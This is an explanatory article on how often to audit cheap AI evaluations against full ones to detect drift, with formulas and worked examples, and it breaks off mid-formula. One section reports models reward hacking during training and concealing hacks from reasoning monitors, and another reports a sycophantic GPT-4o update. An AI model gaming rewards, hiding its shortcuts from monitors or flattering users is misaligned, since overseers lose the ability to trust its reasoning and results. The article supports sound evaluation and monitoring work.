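# Periodic full audits of cheap AI evaluations: how often they are needed to detect drift

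## Cheap evaluations, full evaluations and audits

Teams that build or run AI systems grade each new version before release, compare it with the old one, and keep grading its output once people are using it. The measurement they would most like to have is often too slow or too expensive to use every time, because it may require experts to read every answer, a complete pass through a long series of tests, or an experiment on real users. So teams act on a cheaper measurement each time and occasionally run the expensive one to check that the cheaper one still tracks what they care about.

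A *cheap evaluation* is the routine, inexpensive measurement a team uses as a proxy for the true outcome, such as whether an agent's code is good enough to use. The *full evaluation* is the expensive measurement the team treats as the best available reading of that outcome. In an *audit* (or sentinel audit), the team runs the full evaluation and compares it with the cheap one. How often a team needs an audit, and on how many items, depends on how quickly the two measurements can diverge and how much harm would result if the team didn't notice.

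Full evaluations cost so much that few teams could run them daily. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) cost about $40,000. That paid for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). Agents' results vary from one run to the next, but the total included no repeat runs. Running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. When a full evaluation requires people to read text, time is a tighter limit than money. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week, far more than clinicians could check.

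### Three kinds of cheap evaluation

The most obvious way to make an evaluation cheaper is to run fewer tests. One project, tinyBenchmarks, cut a 14,000-question exam for language models to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) does something similar with whole benchmarks. It uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with fewer than a quarter of the possible scores available, and finds that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. Five benchmark scores were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points, or 4.55 points if the five had to be cheap to run. The method learns from past models how benchmark scores are related, so it depends on new models following the same pattern. Hugging Face reports much smaller reductions for agent benchmarks (2 to 3.5 times) than for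 question-and-answer benchmarks (100 to 200 times).

A team can also keep all the items and replace the graders with a *judge*, a language model that grades another system's output, usually against written criteria. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, uses comparisons by human experts as its main measure and also offers an experimental automated grader. How closely a judge agrees with people varies with the task. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a judge decided whether submissions broke explicit requirements. It matched the majority vote of human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.710 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A judge can serve as either the cheap evaluation or the full one. In the monitor described in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a small judge scores every item at about $0.0002 a call,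 and a stronger judge, at eight times the price, scores a sample.

The last kind is an offline score, which a team computes on stored test cases and uses in place of measuring the effect on users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent. Offline, a judge decides whether each sampled reply resolves the ticket correctly. The company wants to know whether the customer's problem went away, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. Even if the judge agrees with human graders on every reply, a better score may not mean more solved problems.

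In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", and their results were generally good. A small trial with real users was closer to a full evaluation, but its results also looked good and it missed the problem too. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

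### Gap and drift

The *gap* is the difference between the full result and the cheap result on the same items, and it can be large. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues whose automated grader runs tests on the code. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the grader's pass rate was on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. The adjustment was needed because even a full evaluation, the best measure available, can be noisy. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged.

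A gap of 24 points does little harm if it stays at 24, because a team that knows about it can subtract it. A fixed correction cannot correct for *drift*, which is a sudden or gradual change over time in the relation between the cheap evaluation and the true outcome. There is a hint of drift in METR's data. From older models to newer ones, the grader's scores rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no drift. Nearly 300 reviews by paid experts were enough to show with little doubt that there was a gap, but not whether it was growing, because a change in the gap is much harder to measure than the gap itself.

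### Two events that look alike

The *partial-only period* is the period between audits, when the team observes only the cheap evaluation. Its length, measured in time or number of items, is the *audit interval*. During this period, the same line on a dashboard can have quite different causes, for example when a team uses a judge to grade an agent.

| What has happened | Cheap score | Full result | Gap |
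|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steady | Steady | Unchanged |
| The agent got worse, and the judge marks it down | Falls | Falls | Roughly unchanged |
| The judge became stricter | Falls | Steady | Changes |
| The agent got worse in a way the judge misses | Steady | Falls | Changes |

If the agent gets worse and the cheap score falls with it, the team doesn't need an audit to learn that something is wrong, but it may need one to find the cause. As Li points out, the judge is itself a model that a vendor can update without notice, so a falling score may mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. A team that guesses wrong will roll back a working product or ignore a real fault.

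A steady score is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to look. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe how software that writes up medical visits could begin to leave out follow-up instructions while the judge's scores hold steady. Only clinicians who read a sample of the notes would find out. Watching the data from the cheap evaluation more closely does not help if those data have not changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested monitors that check risk-decision systems without waiting for the true outcomes. The monitors caught every shift in the mix of incoming cases. But when the cases looked the same and only their relation to the outcome had changed, the drift was "fundamentally undetectable by label-free proxies", meaning any signal computed without the outcomes.

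Something similar happened to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. While preparing it for a new model, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and the change went out on April 16. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop in one of them, and withdrew the instruction on April 20. This was quick, but the broader evaluations were not run on a schedule. Users had been complaining since March, partly about two earlier changes, and Anthropic was already investigating.

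### A running example

Suppose a team grades a coding agent every day with a judge that agrees with human reviewers on 90% of items. In each audit, human reviewers grade 250 of those items at $80 each, for a total of $20,000. Once every 200 days on average, the relation between the judge's grades and the human grades breaks down, and each day the break goes undetected costs the team $2,000. These figures are invented for illustration.

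An agreement rate of 90%, slightly higher than the judge in *ProjDevBench* achieved, doesn't show how many unsafe cases a judge catches. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 medical notes in which the judge disagrees with clinicians on ten, passing five unsafe notes and failing five safe ones. Agreement is 90% however many of the notes are unsafe, but the judge has caught 45 of the unsafe notes if there are 50 and none if there are only five.

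In the coding example, if the judge has not drifted, an audit should find about 25 disagreements among the 250 items. Say the judge passes 15 items that the reviewers reject and fails 10 that they accept. If the judge passes 175 items in total, the reviewers pass 170, and the gap is two percentage points (70% against 68%). If the judge again passes 175 at a later audit but the reviewers pass only 150, the gap is ten points, even though the daily score has not changed. Most real cases will be less clear, because the number of disagreements varies by chance even when nothing has changed.

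Chance can make an audit miss a real drift or raise a *false alarm*, which is an alarm when no drift has occurred. A false alarm can lead the team to repair a judge that works. The *power* of an audit is the probability that it detects a drift of a stated size when one is present. The same 250 items may be ample for detecting a ten-point change and nearly useless for a two-point one. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a drift to the alarm. A break on the day after an audit will normally go undetected until the next audit, and for longer if that audit misses it.

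With these invented prices, we can rule out both auditing every day and never auditing. Daily audits would cost $20,000 a day to prevent a loss of $2,000 a day. Without audits, the $2,000 daily loss would continue until somebody happened to notice the problem, and after ten days it would equal the cost of an audit.

Between those extremes, an audit plan must specify how many items people review, how often they do it, and what result counts as an alarm. Practitioners tend to settle the first two by rule of thumb. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends reading at least 100 fresh records in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, but doesn't estimate how large a drift 100 records would reveal. Reviewing more items per audit makes drift easier to detect, but on a fixed budget it means fewer audits and a longer wait for the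 next audit after a break. An alarm set at 30 disagreements out of 250 will catch smaller drifts than one set at 40, but it will also go off more often when nothing is wrong.

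## How a cheap evaluation stops tracking the true outcome

A team that adopts a cheap evaluation normally checks it against full results for the systems, tasks and users it has at the time. The two can stop matching later if the team tests a different kind of system or trains one to score well on the cheap evaluation, or if people start using the system for other work. The judge can also change. Only some of these changes leave traces in the cheap evaluation's data.

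### New systems

Methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from a few items learn from the results of older models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests how well they predict when the new model is better than the older ones. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with item-by-item results for at least 84 models. Every method could use the complete results of one group of models, but only a small number of items (50 in the main test) for each model whose score it predicted.

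In one version of the test, the researchers split the models at random, so the new models resembled the old ones. In the other, the methods learned from the lower-scoring half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a new model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
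|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The two regression methods did best on models similar to those they were fitted on, but on stronger models their errors were almost three times those of a plain average. Running four times as many items more than halved the plain average's error but hardly reduced theirs. The regressions relied on a relationship that held for weak models but not for strong ones, and more items reduce only random error, not the error from using the wrong relationship.

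AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) also learns from older models, but like an audit, it uses the new model's actual results on a random sample to correct its predictions. When the predictions are poor, AIPW gains little over a plain average, but their bias does not carry over into its estimate. Its advantage over the plain average shrank from 30% on similar models to 13% on stronger ones, though it still beat the average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) includes a similar test with newer methods. When these learned only from weaker models, a plain random sample again beat all of them except AIPW.

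A team that uses a random sample loses some accuracy on familiar models, but perhaps not much. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), random samples of the TruthfulQA benchmark had an average error of 3.88 points across six sample sizes, from 2% to 50% of the items, compared with 2.87 points for the best method.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose their five best benchmarks using the same score table on which they measured the error of 3.93 points, so that figure is weak evidence of the error on future models. They also ran a stricter test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, their method used only scores from models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

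Even these figures understate the method's error, because the researchers count each score they revealed as a prediction with zero error. Suppose a model has 30 known scores and the method sees ten of them. The median over all 30 is then roughly the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores that the method had to predict. Part of the fall from 9.20 to 2.57 therefore comes from including more zeros in the median. Predictions for the newest third of models were also worse when the method learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third.

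*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses 11 tables of public scores to compare seven ways of choosing which benchmarks to run when a team can't run them all. It recommends choosing so that every benchmark has a close stand-in among those the team runs. This rule ranked at or near the top on models released later, but even the best of the seven rules can still predict new models' scores badly. Smola also warns that a team can overestimate the accuracy of its predictions if it calculates that accuracy from past models and has too little data on how the benchmarks are related.

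Some cheap signals carry over to stronger systems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses benchmarks on which models score too high for the scores to distinguish them. A judge compares two models' transcripts, and the paper uses these comparisons to predict the models' wider capabilities. The predictions held up for models more capable than those used for calibration, and they beat a baseline method on all eight open-weight models and all six closed ones. But the errors varied substantially from one release period to the next, so a team could not have used the error measured in one period to predict the error in the next.

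### Training on the cheap score

Drift becomes more systematic when the cheap evaluation is also the training signal. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that exploit the grader's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model scores answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Human judgments at this scale would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then began to fall.

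The researchers fitted simple curves to the gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, which measures how far the model's output has moved. One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. The gain in the gold score is then

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far from the start. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise its score, the curve is

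R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

In these experiments, the gap depends on how hard the team has optimised, not on how much time has passed. A day of intensive training could therefore cause more drift than a year of leaving a system alone. An early audit can also be misleading, because the true outcome improves until it reaches its peak. The team then has an apparent reason to continue, even though the gap may already be growing. Choosing the best of *n* answers is also a form of optimisation, though it involves no training, so a team that always releases the version its judge scores highest is applying some of the same pressure.

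In a more recent case, the cheap evaluation is reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which takes less time than checking whether every solution works. Developers search this text for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

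Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the first run.

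A team that counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features of the solutions, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). At the end of training, the reasoning was still useful because it made some mention of nearly two thirds of hacks, but the team's word count was no longer comparable with the one from the start.

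Reasoning can also become misleading without such an accident. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking in a range of open models trained with reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common safeguard against over-optimisation that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. The models in these runs still learned to hack, but the penalty made their written reasoning a worse guide to what they were doing, because it now described genuine attempts to solve the problem.

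### Changes in inputs and users

A stored test set represents the inputs a team had when it built the set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, following the original procedure closely. Existing image classifiers were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new images, which the researchers attributed to those images being slightly harder. The classifiers' ranking changed little, so a team could still have relied on the old test to choose between them, but not to promise customers a certain accuracy.

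When a judge grades live work, a change in the mix of tasks is enough to change the gap between its pass rate and the reviewers'. Suppose in the coding example the judge's pass rate is 1 point above the reviewers' on bug fixes and 11 points above on new features. If 90% of the tasks are bug fixes, the overall gap is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 points, as in the first audit. If users then start asking for new features half the time, the gap becomes 6 points, even though neither the agent nor the judge has changed.

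A team that records the type of each task can see this shift and recalculate the gap without another audit, as long as the gap for each type has stayed the same. The team can't confirm from the cheap data that these gaps have stayed the same.

### Two worlds with the same cheap data

Two hypothetical versions of the same day at the coding company, World A and World B, illustrate the problem. In both, users send the same 250 requests, the agent writes the same code and the judge passes the same 175 items. But in World B, the company upgraded a software library the night before, and 20 of the passed items use a function that no longer exists. The judge reads only the request and the code, so it gives the same grades in both worlds. Human reviewers run the code, so they would get different results.

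| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, reviewers accept | 160 | 140 |
| Judge passes, reviewers reject | 15 | 35 |
| Judge fails, reviewers accept | 10 | 10 |
| Judge fails, reviewers reject | 65 | 65 |
| **Judge's pass rate** | 70% | 70% |
| **Reviewers' acceptance rate** | 68% | 60% |

A monitor that looks for drift using only the requests, the code and the grades must give the same result in both worlds, because these are identical in both. If it raises an alarm in World B, it would also have raised one in World A, where nothing is wrong.

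More formally, let X be everything in the cheap data and Y the true outcomes. The two worlds have the same distribution of X and differ only in the distribution of Y given X. Any alarm computed from X alone, even with some randomness added, therefore has the same probability in both:

P(alarm in World B) = P(alarm in World A).

The left side is the monitor's power against this drift, and the right side is its false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore detect the broken library 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising alarms at random 5% of the time.

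Earlier audits don't help distinguish the two worlds either, because they took place before the upgrade and gave the same results in both. Reviewing some of today's items does help, because of the items the judge passes, reviewers would reject about 9% in World A and 20% in World B.

Recording the library version would have caught this particular change, which is a good reason to record more. The company could still miss changes in whatever it doesn't record, such as a new security rule or a change in what customers need. Many real drifts do show up in the cheap data, but a team can't conclude that nothing has drifted just because its monitor raises no alarm, unless it assumes that drift would have shown up in the data the monitor uses.

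### What label-free monitors assume

Some monitors rely on such an assumption and are designed to detect failures without any true outcomes, or *labels*. One is D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It monitors a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. D3M is meant to raise an alarm only when the classifier is getting worse, whereas a simpler monitor might also raise one for harmless changes in the inputs.

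D3M monitors a classifier by measuring disagreement. During training, it learns a range of plausible versions of the classifier's last layer instead of a single one. The team then takes many samples of ordinary inputs and records, for each sample, how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the classifier's main prediction, which gives a normal range of disagreement. Once the classifier is in use, the monitor repeats the calculation on new inputs and raises an alarm if the result is above, say, the 95th percentile of that range. With that threshold, it should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

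D3M is based on the idea that plausible versions of a classifier tend to disagree on inputs where the training data don't determine the answer, and that the classifier is more likely to be wrong on those inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful changes and resists flagging harmless ones, under assumptions about how the inputs change and how the true labels relate to them. They test it on heart-disease records from different hospitals, the original and new CIFAR-10 images, microscope slides of tissue, and hospital records used to predict deaths within 14 days. They report few false alarms for harmless changes and detection rates competitive with those of earlier methods for harmful ones. Unlike most of those methods, D3M doesn't need access to the training data once the classifier is in use.

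The two-worlds argument still holds despite these results. In World B the inputs are the same as before, so the plausible versions disagree as much as before, and D3M would raise an alarm only at its false-alarm rate. D3M can also miss drift when the inputs change, if all the plausible versions make the same mistake on the new inputs.

A judge that answers "pass" or "fail" is a classifier, so a team could in principle monitor it with D3M. But D3M needs access to the judge's internal features and a specially trained last layer, which a team normally can't get if it rents the judge from a vendor.

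## How large an audit must be

How many items an audit needs depends mainly on the smallest drift the team wants to catch.

### The basic formula

For a single item, let *s* be the judge's grade and *y* the reviewers' grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The gap on that item is

d = y − s.

An item's gap, d, is 0 when the grades agree, −1 when the judge passes an item that the reviewers reject, and +1 when the judge rejects an item that the reviewers pass. In the first audit of the coding example, 15 items had a gap of −1, 10 had +1 and the other 225 had 0. The average is −0.02, the same two-point gap as before. The variance is 25/250 − 0.02², or about 0.10, so the standard deviation, sd(d), is about 0.316.

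The average gap over *n* random items has a standard error of sd(d)/√n. Suppose the team already knows the normal gap and worries that the judge will become too lenient. It raises an alarm if the average falls more than z_α standard errors below normal, and z_α = 1.645 gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For the audit to have 80% power, the drift must push the average another z_β = 0.842 standard errors past that threshold. The smallest shift δ that the audit can reliably detect is therefore

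δ = (z_α + z_β) · sd(d) / √n,

and solving for *n* gives

n = ((z_α + z_β) · sd(d) / δ)².

Detecting a shift of five points takes (2.487 × 0.316 / 0.05)², or about 250 items. At $80 an item, that is the $20,000 audit in the example. The judge normally passes five more of the 250 items than the reviewers do, and the team should raise an alarm if the difference reaches 14. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many items. A two-point shift needs about 1,550 items, which cost $124,000.

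The formula assumes that drift leaves sd(d) unchanged, so it slightly understates the audit size needed. If the gap widens by five points because the judge passes more bad code, disagreements rise from 10% of items to 15%, and sd(d) rises to 0.38. The audit of 250 items then has 76% power, and the team needs about 280 items for 80%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) allows for this by using one standard deviation for the normal state and another for the changed one. It calculates how many items are needed to show that a safety judge changes its verdicts more often than the 5% expected from random variation. With a stricter 2.5% false-alarm rate in each direction, this takes 185 items if the excess is five points and 477 if it is three.

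The 5% false-alarm rate is also per audit, so a team that repeats the test every week will raise more false alarms over a year unless it combines the audits into one test.

### Pairing and the baseline

The judge grades all of the agent's work, so the team knows the judge's pass rate almost exactly. The team could compare that rate with the reviewers' acceptance rate on a random sample, without using the judge's grades on the same items. In this unpaired audit, var(y) replaces var(d) in the formula. When reviewers accept half the items, var(y) is 0.25 and detecting a five-point shift takes about 620 items. At the 68% acceptance rate in the example, it takes about 540.

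Pairing helps because some items are easy and others hard for any agent, and that variation largely cancels when the team subtracts one grade from the other. The exact relation is

var(d) = var(y) + var(s) − 2 cov(y, s).

If the two grades have equal variances, pairing them reduces the noise only when their correlation is above 0.5. The correlation is 0.77 in the coding example. If a judge's correlation were 0.3, the team would do better to ignore the item-by-item grades.

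The calculations so far assume the normal gap is known, but a team has to estimate it from an earlier audit. If that audit had *n₀* items and the new one has *n*, the variance of the measured change is var(d) · (1/n + 1/n₀). Two audits of 250 items therefore have only about 55% power to detect a five-point shift between them, and the team needs about 500 items in each to reach 80%. If the earlier audit had 1,000 items, later audits need about 330. If it had 240, no later audit can reach 80% power, however large.

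| Shift to detect | Paired, known baseline | Paired, baseline from an equally large audit | Unpaired, known baseline, half passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 items | 124 in each | 155 |
| 5 points | 250 | 500 in each | 620 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 3,100 in each | 3,900 |

A good baseline is worthwhile because the team can reuse it in every later audit. The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the baseline's uncertainty by raising an alarm only when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original one by more than a chosen tolerance. One simple bound the paper mentions, Hoeffding's inequality, makes no assumption about the shape of the data. With 250 baseline items and 95% confidence, it puts the upper bound 7.7 percentage points above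 the estimate, so a five-point drift could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Correcting many cheap scores with a few full ones

A team may also want to know the agent's true acceptance rate, and here the judge's grades on unreviewed items are useful. In *two-phase sampling*, the team collects cheap scores for *N* items and full results for a random *n* of them. The modern form is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which estimates the true average as

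θ̂ = (1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ).

The first sum runs over all *N* items and the second over the *n* reviewed ones, so the estimate is the judge's pass rate plus the average gap. If the judge passes 70% of 10,000 items and the audit finds an average gap of −2 points, the estimate is 68%. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have had the same estimator since 1976.

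Like AIPW, PPI keeps bias in the cheap scores out of the estimate. As *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) explains, the first term has expected value E(s) and the second has expected value E(y) − E(s), so their sum has expected value E(y). This works only if the team picks the reviewed items at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with judges that score everything too high, share most of their errors, or get the scale backwards on about 8% of items. The method's error guarantees hold in all three cases because they depend on the random audits. Judge quality affects only how many human labels the method needs.

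A bad judge can still add noise, so the tuned version of PPI, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = ȳₙ + λ(s̄_N − s̄ₙ),

where the bars are averages over *n* or *N* items. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain estimator, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight, the variance is

var(θ̂) = var(y) · ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N),

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and full results on the same item. The judge can predict a share ρ² of the variation in the full results, and more cheap scores reduce the error from that share. Only full results reduce the rest.

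*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to plan studies. Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 human reviews and ρ² is 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 items, the team needs 65 human reviews. If it grades only 400, the team needs 93. Even with unlimited judge grades, the team needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60.

The best split of a budget depends on the two prices. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

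n/N = √( ((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) · (c_cheap/c_full) ).

With ρ = 0.8 and a full result that costs a hundred times as much as a cheap one, this share is √(0.5625 × 0.01) = 7.5%. The team then gets the same precision for about 46% of what full results alone would cost. Because of the square root, the share falls slowly as the judge gets cheaper, and it is still 0.75% when a full result costs ten thousand times as much as a cheap one.

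In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the same kind of rule for the untuned estimator, and a second rule that sends more items to the expensive rater where the cheap one is likely to be wrong. They tested both on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, with a small fine-tuned model as the cheap rater and the majority of ten calls to a larger model as the expensive one. The second rule reached an error of five points with about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, it was only slightly better than picking items at random, because the cheap rater's stated uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly.

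*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calculates that expensive labels for about 17% of its items would have been optimal, but it used them for only 5%. That was enough to rank systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

### When the judge saves little

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find how good a judge must be to justify this added complexity. The gains became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each human label gave as much precision as roughly one and a half labels without a judge. Below 0.2 there was almost no gain. The judge in the coding example has a ρ² of 0.59, so with plenty of judge grades, 250 reviews estimate the acceptance rate about as precisely as 600 reviews without a judge. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and refuses to report results from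 fewer than 15. These minimums keep the statistical methods reliable, but an audit that meets them may still have very little power.

Using a judge reduces the required audit size less when the team compares two versions of an agent than when it evaluates one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) estimates the difference between the two versions' results on the same task. The versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has to predict the few results that differ. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between judged and true results was 0.31 for a single version and 0.21 for the difference between two.

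Li simulated audits of 80 tasks. Without the judge, the 95% interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide. Tuned PPI narrowed it to 14.2, while the untuned version widened it to 19.8. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the tuned version narrowed the interval more, by 13%. With only 20 audited tasks from that set, though, its intervals contained the true difference 90% of the time instead of 95%, so Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

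Li also calculates the audit size for two versions that differ by five points overall and have different results on a quarter of the tasks. On a 300-task benchmark, the team needs full results on 217 tasks to detect the difference, or 202 with a fairly good judge. These numbers apply only to the difference on those 300 tasks. To show a difference on future tasks of the same kind, the team needs 778 tasks without the judge or 613 with it, both more than the benchmark contains.

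### Estimating the average is not detecting drift

The 7.5% rule minimizes the cost of estimating the true average. A team looking for drift needs to know whether the gap has changed, and judge grades on unreviewed items help little in measuring that change. In the coding example, even unlimited extra judge grades would reduce the variance of the estimated gap by only about 10%.

Detecting drift therefore takes a certain number of reviews, regardless of how many tasks the agent completes. If it completes 1,000 tasks in the period, auditing 7.5% of them means 75 reviews, which have about 39% power to detect a five-point shift. If it completes 20,000, the same rule gives 1,500 reviews, about six times as many as are needed to detect that shift. The estimation formula also takes ρ as given, but drift may change it. How much power each audit should have depends on how often the team audits, so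 the team has to choose size and interval together.

### Drift in one category

Suppose that 10% of the agent's tasks involve databases, and the gap on those tasks widens by 20 points. The average gap over all tasks widens by only two points, which takes about 1,550 random items to detect. If the team audits the database tasks separately, it needs only about 22 of them, even after allowing for the extra disagreements that such a large drift causes. A random audit of 250 items would include about 25 database tasks, so the team may be able to detect the drift by breaking down the results by category.

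But the team doesn't know in advance which category will drift. If it tests ten categories at a 5% false-alarm rate each, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per category brings that chance back to about 5% and raises the requirement to about 40 items per category, or 400 in all. That is about a quarter of 1,550, though the figure is rough because the formula is less accurate for small samples.

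A judge's agreement with experts can vary greatly between categories. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which kappa between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. To estimate an overall average, Kim recommends more human reviews in categories where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. With 500 items in each of two categories and ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan is to review 33 items in the first and 61 in the second. This total of 94 is only slightly below the 101 needed with equal sampling. Dividing the audit by category helps much more with detecting drift in a single category than with estimating the average.

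### Rare failures

Some failures, such as code that deletes a customer's data, matter even if they are too rare to move the average. A judge can miss them despite high overall agreement, as in the example of the unsafe medical notes. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to check a grammar test made of sentence pairs, 5.5% of which were faulty. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, while a single human found 47%.

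An audit that finds no failures still leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of about

p ≤ 3/n.

After 250 clean reviews, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 clean reviews, which would cost $240,000.

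Changes in a rare failure are even harder to detect. If the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, the expected number of failures in 250 items rises from 0.5 to 2.5. An alarm set at two failures would go off about 9% of the time when the rate hadn't changed, so the team has to set it at three to keep false alarms below 5%. The audit would then miss the fivefold increase more than half the time. Reviewing more of the risky items can help if the team can identify them. The team must still give every other item some chance of review and weight the results accordingly, or it will learn nothing about failures in items it thought were safe.

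### Can 30 to 50 items detect a small change in kappa?

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends a much smaller check. A team keeps a frozen set of items and has the judge grade them again whenever the model or its settings change. If the items have fixed human labels, the set is called an *anchor set*, and it tests whether the judge has changed. For labels with only a few categories, the paper recommends 30 to 50 items as enough to detect a kappa change of more than 0.05, though its default for most uses is 100. A change below 0.05 is a pass, and 0.05 to 0.10 is a warning. At 0.10 or more, the team should stop and investigate or go back to the old judge.

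Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

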